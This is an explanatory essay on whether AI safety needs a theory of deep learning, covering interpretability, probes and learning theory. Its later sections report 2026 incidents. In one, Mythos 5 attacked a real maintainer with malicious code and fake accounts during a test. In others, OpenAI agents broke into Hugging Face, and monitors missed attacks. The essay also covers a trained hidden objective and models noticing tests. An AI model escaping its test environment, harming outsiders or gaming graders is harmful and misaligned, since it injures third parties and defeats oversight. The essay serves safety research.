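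Hendrycks also points to the field's record. In one study, a neuron in a language model seemed to have a clear meaning, but the pattern vanished when researchers tried a different set of texts. Researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the neurons behind one task in a 70-billion-parameter model, but their explanation fit less well when the task's format changed slightly. DeepMind later made sparse autoencoders a lower priority after they did worse than a simple baseline at spotting harmful intent. Hendrycks prefers to look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, and then strengthen or weaken those patterns. He has worked on this method himself.

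The argument from size is convincing when applied to explaining a whole model in a paragraph, but it doesn't rule out explaining one answer at a time, as Transluce did, or gradually writing a long manual that no single person knows by heart, as aircraft makers do. Meteorologists can ignore individual molecules only because they have good equations for how air moves in bulk. Deep learning has few such equations, and researchers who want a theory aim to find more.

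### A mechanics of learning

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, agree that training and using large models "remains more alchemy than science", but they think a theory is beginning to emerge, which they call learning mechanics. It would treat training as physicists treat motion, with the weights moving under forces that come from the data, the task and the network's design. From these forces it would predict broad quantities, such as the course of training, the statistics of the final weights and the network's performance.

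Some researchers count five kinds of results as the beginnings of such an understanding. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly, and can work out how others would behave if infinitely large. They have found simple laws that real networks obey, such as scaling laws, which describe how a model's error falls as it gets more data, computing power and weights. They increasingly understand the settings engineers used to tune by trial and error. For example, engineers can now find a good step size on a small network and reuse it on a much wider one. Networks with different designs also often learn similar things, which suggests that a common explanation exists.

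One of the laws extends a result from the one-weight model, where training settled only if the step size was below 0.25. The error there is (2w − 10)², or 4(w − 5)², and its gradient is 8(w − 5). Each step therefore multiplies the distance between w and 5 by 1 − 8 × the step size, and the distance shrinks only if the step size is less than 2/8, or 0.25. The 8 is the curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes with w. Training is therefore stable if the curvature is less than 2 divided by the step size.

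In a large network the curvature depends on the direction of movement and changes as the weights move. Researchers call the largest curvature at any point the sharpness. When they train networks using all the examples at every step, the sharpness usually climbs to about 2 divided by the step size and then stays near that value. With a step size of 0.02, it would climb to about 100. Past that limit, the swings push the weights towards flatter regions, which brings the sharpness back down, so the swings don't keep growing as they do in the one-weight model. Theorists can now predict the path of the weights closely in such cases, though they can't yet explain why the sharpness climbs in realistic networks. This is much the kind of work that Rahimi and Recht asked for in 2017.

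Simon and colleagues give safety as one reason to keep developing learning mechanics, a theory of deep learning. They argue that governments will probably have to regulate powerful AI, and that it is hard to regulate something nobody can describe clearly. A theory could identify the quantities worth measuring. It could also give interpretability firmer foundations, since researchers still have no agreed mathematical definition of a feature. They compare learning mechanics to physics and interpretability to biology, and place a model's personality and goals at a further level, which they compare to psychology.

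By their own account, then, the theory is furthest from explaining what safety writers most want to know. It describes averages, and a company could predict a model's average error to three decimal places without learning whether the model will deceive anyone. The practical goals they list, such as better performance from the same computing budget, also fit Soares's worry that a science of AI would make AI more powerful before making it safer.

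### What the training data leave open

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, want a theory aimed more directly at alignment. They point out that most alignment methods work by changing the data a model learns from. Developers show the model good answers, or reward the answers people prefer, and hope that the right structure forms inside. But two networks can do equally well on the same training data and behave differently on other inputs. In the one-weight example, the input 2 should give 10. Multiplying by 5 and adding 8 both do that, so no test that uses only the input 2 can distinguish the two rules. For an input of 3, the first rule gives 15 and the second gives 11.

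One might hope to solve this with data that rule out every answer except the right one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that even this may not be enough, because learning can favour a simple rule that is slightly wrong over a complicated one that is right. They use a result from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, in which each candidate solution pays a penalty of roughly

error × n + complexity × log n,

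where n is the number of training examples, and the solution with the lower penalty wins. Suppose the simple rule's error is higher by 0.01 per example and its complexity is lower by 10. It then wins as long as 0.01n is less than 10 log n, which is true up to about 9,100 examples. Beyond that the accurate rule takes over, because the cost of errors grows faster than the cost of complexity.

If the accurate rule is "do what people want, with all the exceptions" and the simple one is "do what usually gets approval", a model could learn the simple one even from flawless data. The mathematics describes an idealised statistical learner, not gradient descent, so it shows how this could happen but not how often it does. Training followed a similar pattern in an experiment with small networks built like language models, moving first towards a simpler solution and later towards a more complex one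 that fitted the data better.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues compare the present state of AI to the early steam engine, which engineers developed by tinkering. As they pushed engines to higher pressures and temperatures, people died in accidents, and making engines safe required a better theory of heat. The researchers hope that alignment can likewise stop being "a form of alchemy" and become engineering, in which developers know what structure a given set of data will produce in a model. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own actions, makes this harder because the model helps create the data that shape it. A theory would have to predict the data and the model together.

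## Can safety work make progress without a theory?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, disagreed with Rahimi about the history of technology. In his 2017 reply, he argued that useful devices have almost always come before the theory that explains them. He said theorists like simple problems and won't take on a complicated one until it has some practical importance. He gave five examples: the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics, radio before information theory, and the computer before computer science.

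Builders often get ahead of theorists, and the steam engine is his best example. Thomas Newcomen's engines were pumping water out of mines by 1712, and Sadi Carnot didn't publish his theory of heat engines until 1824. His other examples are more mixed. Spectacle-makers built telescopes before anyone could explain them, but scholars had studied refraction for centuries. The Wright brothers flew without a good theory of lift, though they had first measured the lift of dozens of model wings in a wind tunnel. Radio and computing had a good deal of theory to start from. Radio came before Claude Shannon's information theory, but only after James Clerk Maxwell's equations had predicted radio waves and Heinrich Hertz had gone looking for them. Alan Turing described a universal computer in 1936, years before engineers built an electronic one.

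LeCun also thought that demanding theory does harm. He wrote that machine learning researchers abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because nobody could prove that training would settle on a good answer, even though the networks often worked well. He compared this to searching for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else. Windows on Theory partly defends searching under the street light, since someone who wants to map the terrain, not just find the keys, may do well to start where the light is good and work outwards. People arguing about how to do alignment research have since quoted LeCun's reply as a warning against forcing the problem into existing theories.

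In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi conceded that alchemical methods speed the field up and fix immediate problems. He thought the problem was teaching rather than a lack of mathematics. Experts like LeCun had built up their intuitions over many experiments, and the results looked like magic to newcomers. Rahimi wanted the experts to pass on what they knew as simple experiments and theorems.

Most of LeCun's examples are about getting a device to work rather than making it safe, but engineers have also made devices safer without a full theory. In the 1830s, when boiler explosions were killing steamboat passengers, the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia tested the popular explanations. One was that water in an overheated boiler turned into explosive hydrogen, and the experiments counted against it. Physicists didn't work out the laws of thermodynamics until around 1850. However, the investigators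 had many burst boilers to learn from, and no explosion was big enough to stop their work.

### Alchemy as a stage

The physicist Robbert Dijkgraaf took LeCun's side in Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* (2021). People sailed ships for thousands of years before anyone wrote down the equations of fluid motion, and scholars now see alchemy as a useful and perhaps necessary forerunner of chemistry. Dijkgraaf adds that alchemy was also a "hyper-science" that overpromised and underdelivered, and he only hopes that today's tinkering will lead to a deeper understanding. Alchemy lasted well over a thousand years, so even if today's tinkering is a similar stage, we can't tell from the analogy how long it will last.

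Alexey Guzey applied the comparison to alignment itself in *AI Alignment Is Turning from Alchemy Into Chemistry* (2023). Guzey wrote that for years the field had produced long essays about superintelligence and almost nothing that a machine learning researcher could test. He changed his mind because of a method from Collin Burns and colleagues for finding what a language model "believes", rather than what it outputs, without anyone labelling answers as true or false.

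The method searches a model's activations for a pattern that gives a statement and its negation opposite scores. If "Paris is in France" scores 0.9, then "Paris is not in France" should score about 0.1. Many things besides truth fit this pattern. In December 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that when they added a random word, such as "banana", to the end of each example, the method often detected the added word instead of whether the statement was true. It could also detect the opinion of a character in the text.

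Guzey had said that the method probably wouldn't solve alignment and that he didn't know whether the field was turning into chemistry. The method's failure is still fairly good evidence for his broader point. Other researchers showed by experiment what was wrong with it in only about a year, and nobody can test an essay about superintelligence that way.

### Settling for partial understanding

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind once thought researchers might come to understand everything important in large models. In an early project he had worked out how a small network did clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2, using an elegant method it had learned that involved sines and cosines. By 2025 he no longer expected such full understanding, he told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He had at first given interpretability a low chance of being "an incredibly big deal", and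 now gave it a high chance of being a medium one. He doesn't think any method can guarantee that a network isn't deceptive, just as nobody can guarantee that a particular person will never betray them.

Nanda wants developers to combine several imperfect checks. How much that helps depends on whether the checks fail in different ways. Two checks that each miss one deceptive model in ten would together miss one in a hundred if their failures were unrelated, but one in ten if they both missed the same models.

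His team explained its change of direction in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). The team had been disappointed by attempts, including its own, to reverse-engineer whole models, and found that most existing techniques struggled with large models that reason at length and act in complicated settings. It now tries to judge each project by its success on a task, such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model, and it starts with the simplest method that might work. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites a case from Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, in which steering a Claude model by adjusting its activations worked better than more complex methods.

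The linear probe, one of the simple tools, is a weighted sum of a model's activations. Suppose a layer has only two activations, which average (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives the weights (2, −1). A typical harmful request then scores 2 × 3 − 1 = 5 and a typical harmless one scores 2 × 1 − 2 = 0, so a sensible cut-off is the midpoint, 2.5. A new request with activations (2.5, 1.5) scores 3.5, and the probe flags it. Real probes use thousands of activations and choose the weights by standard statistical methods, but the sum still takes so little computation that it can be run every time someone uses the model.

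Using probes to study jailbreaks, Nanda and his colleagues found that a model tricked into helping with a harmful request often still represented the request as harmful. The jailbreak had kept that information from leading to a refusal, so a probe placed earlier in the network could still detect it. When the interviewer said that probes had caught 99.9% of cases, Nanda warned that people would be more impressed than they should be. The probe detected harmful requests, not harmful intentions in the model, and people had not yet had much chance to try to fool it. Even an accurate probe can also produce mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and the probe classifies both harmful and harmless requests correctly 99.9% of the time, about ten of every eleven alarms will be false.

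A probe for lying is harder to build, because researchers need examples that they know are lies, and a model that gives a false answer may just be mistaken. One solution is to train a model to be deceptive. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models, the automatic graders used in training, would score highly, even when users wouldn't want it. For example, it put chocolate in recipes where chocolate didn't belong. Four teams who didn't know the objective then tried to discover it. The three teams that could examine the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed.

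The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to expose odd behaviour. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that one team with a sparse autoencoder won so quickly that its member in New York had finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast started work. With only four teams, it is hard to know how much the sparse autoencoder helped beyond access to the training data. But the result suggests that outside testers who can only send prompts are at a serious disadvantage.

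### Replaying an attack

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has used experiments to examine a failure in its own testing. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise and deliberately left it connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. It called the people it targeted "personas", so one natural explanation was that it had mistaken them for characters in the exercise.

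Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident. During a long task, a model summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 corrections, which suggested or stated that the internet was real and that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They then let the model continue, with a simulator supplying the responses so that nobody could be harmed.

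If a mistaken belief had caused the attack, the corrections should have made attacks rarer. But Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs that had the full 16 corrections. (The true rate could still be as low as about 89%, but 25 out of 25 rules out a large drop.) Yet when the researchers asked it directly, about four corrections were enough for it to usually answer that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced the attacks to three runs in 25. So the model could act on what the summary said, but facts about the victim didn't stop it.

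The researchers suspect "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked about the maintainer, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the computer's clock showed 2026, which was the correct year. Training may have favoured reasoning that lets a model finish its task, but the researchers didn't have enough information about Mythos 5's training to check. Their experiment made one explanation much less plausible without establishing another, roughly as the Franklin Institute's hydrogen test did for boiler explosions.

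Anthropic had to revise a similar explanation of its own. It had found other exercises in which Claude models broke into real systems through an internet connection that was supposed to be off. In July 2026 it said that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. By September, after replays and other tests, it regretted making such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed." In its replays of one of these incidents, clearer signs that the target was real barely changed what Mythos 5 did, but the model stopped when the evidence became unambiguous. Beliefs about the target may therefore matter when the evidence is that clear.

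### What testing missed

These experiments came after the attacks. Anthropic admits that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present." It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real. It has since added one but expects other gaps remain.

A theory of deep learning wouldn't help a company that doesn't use the evidence it already has. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be solving a test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI tests its models extensively, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

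Investigators worked out what had happened largely by reading the agents' written reasoning. VandeHei and Allen report that one agent noted the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." There was so much reasoning to read that the investigators had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

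Written reasoning is also risky to depend on. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and found that they would have missed one of Mythos 5's attacks, because the reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. Nanda's approach has to avoid this shared blind spot. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "alignment auditing is starting to get really hard" and that keeping up would take new techniques, such as interpretability-based ones.

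### The next model, and the next mistake

People who accept all these results can still disagree about whether experiments on today's models will help with stronger ones. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 invented hacking exercises, and the results provide some evidence for both sides. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 500 runs. Its successor GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 7% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. GPT-6 Astra usually stated that the responses it got were fabricated, so it might behave differently in a real exercise. Still, GPT-5.5's record would have been a very poor guide to the models that followed.

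But when GPT-5.5 gave up on an attack, its reasoning was mainly about practical obstacles, whereas some other models mainly described the attack as harmful or out of scope. A more capable model can get past practical obstacles, so testers who asked why GPT-5.5 had behaved well, and not only how often, would have had reason to worry about its successors.

By contrast, Anthropic's newer models tried to deliver malicious code less often. Mythos 5 tried to in 60% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. The newer models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the models' alignment improved or they just got better at noticing tests.

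Nanda expects some findings to last longer than others. He thinks models will probably keep representing many concepts as simple directions in their activations, which is why probes work, but that deception may look different inside a model that reasons at length than inside an ordinary one. He would retest each finding on every new generation of models. Retesting works only if a new model can be tested before it is dangerous, and Soares's main worry is that the conditions that matter most can't be created in advance.

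The other disagreement is whether people will be able to correct their mistakes. Sweden kept building ships after the warship *Vasa* sank on its first voyage in 1628. The failures of 2026 have been correctable in the same way. OpenAI slowed its most advanced training to strengthen its security, according to VandeHei and Allen, and Anthropic has changed its tests and monitoring.

But developers first have to notice a mistake. One of the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in September happened in January. A search of about 141,000 transcripts missed it, although Claude had made no attempt to hide what it was doing. Staff found it only in August, while gathering records for outside investigators.
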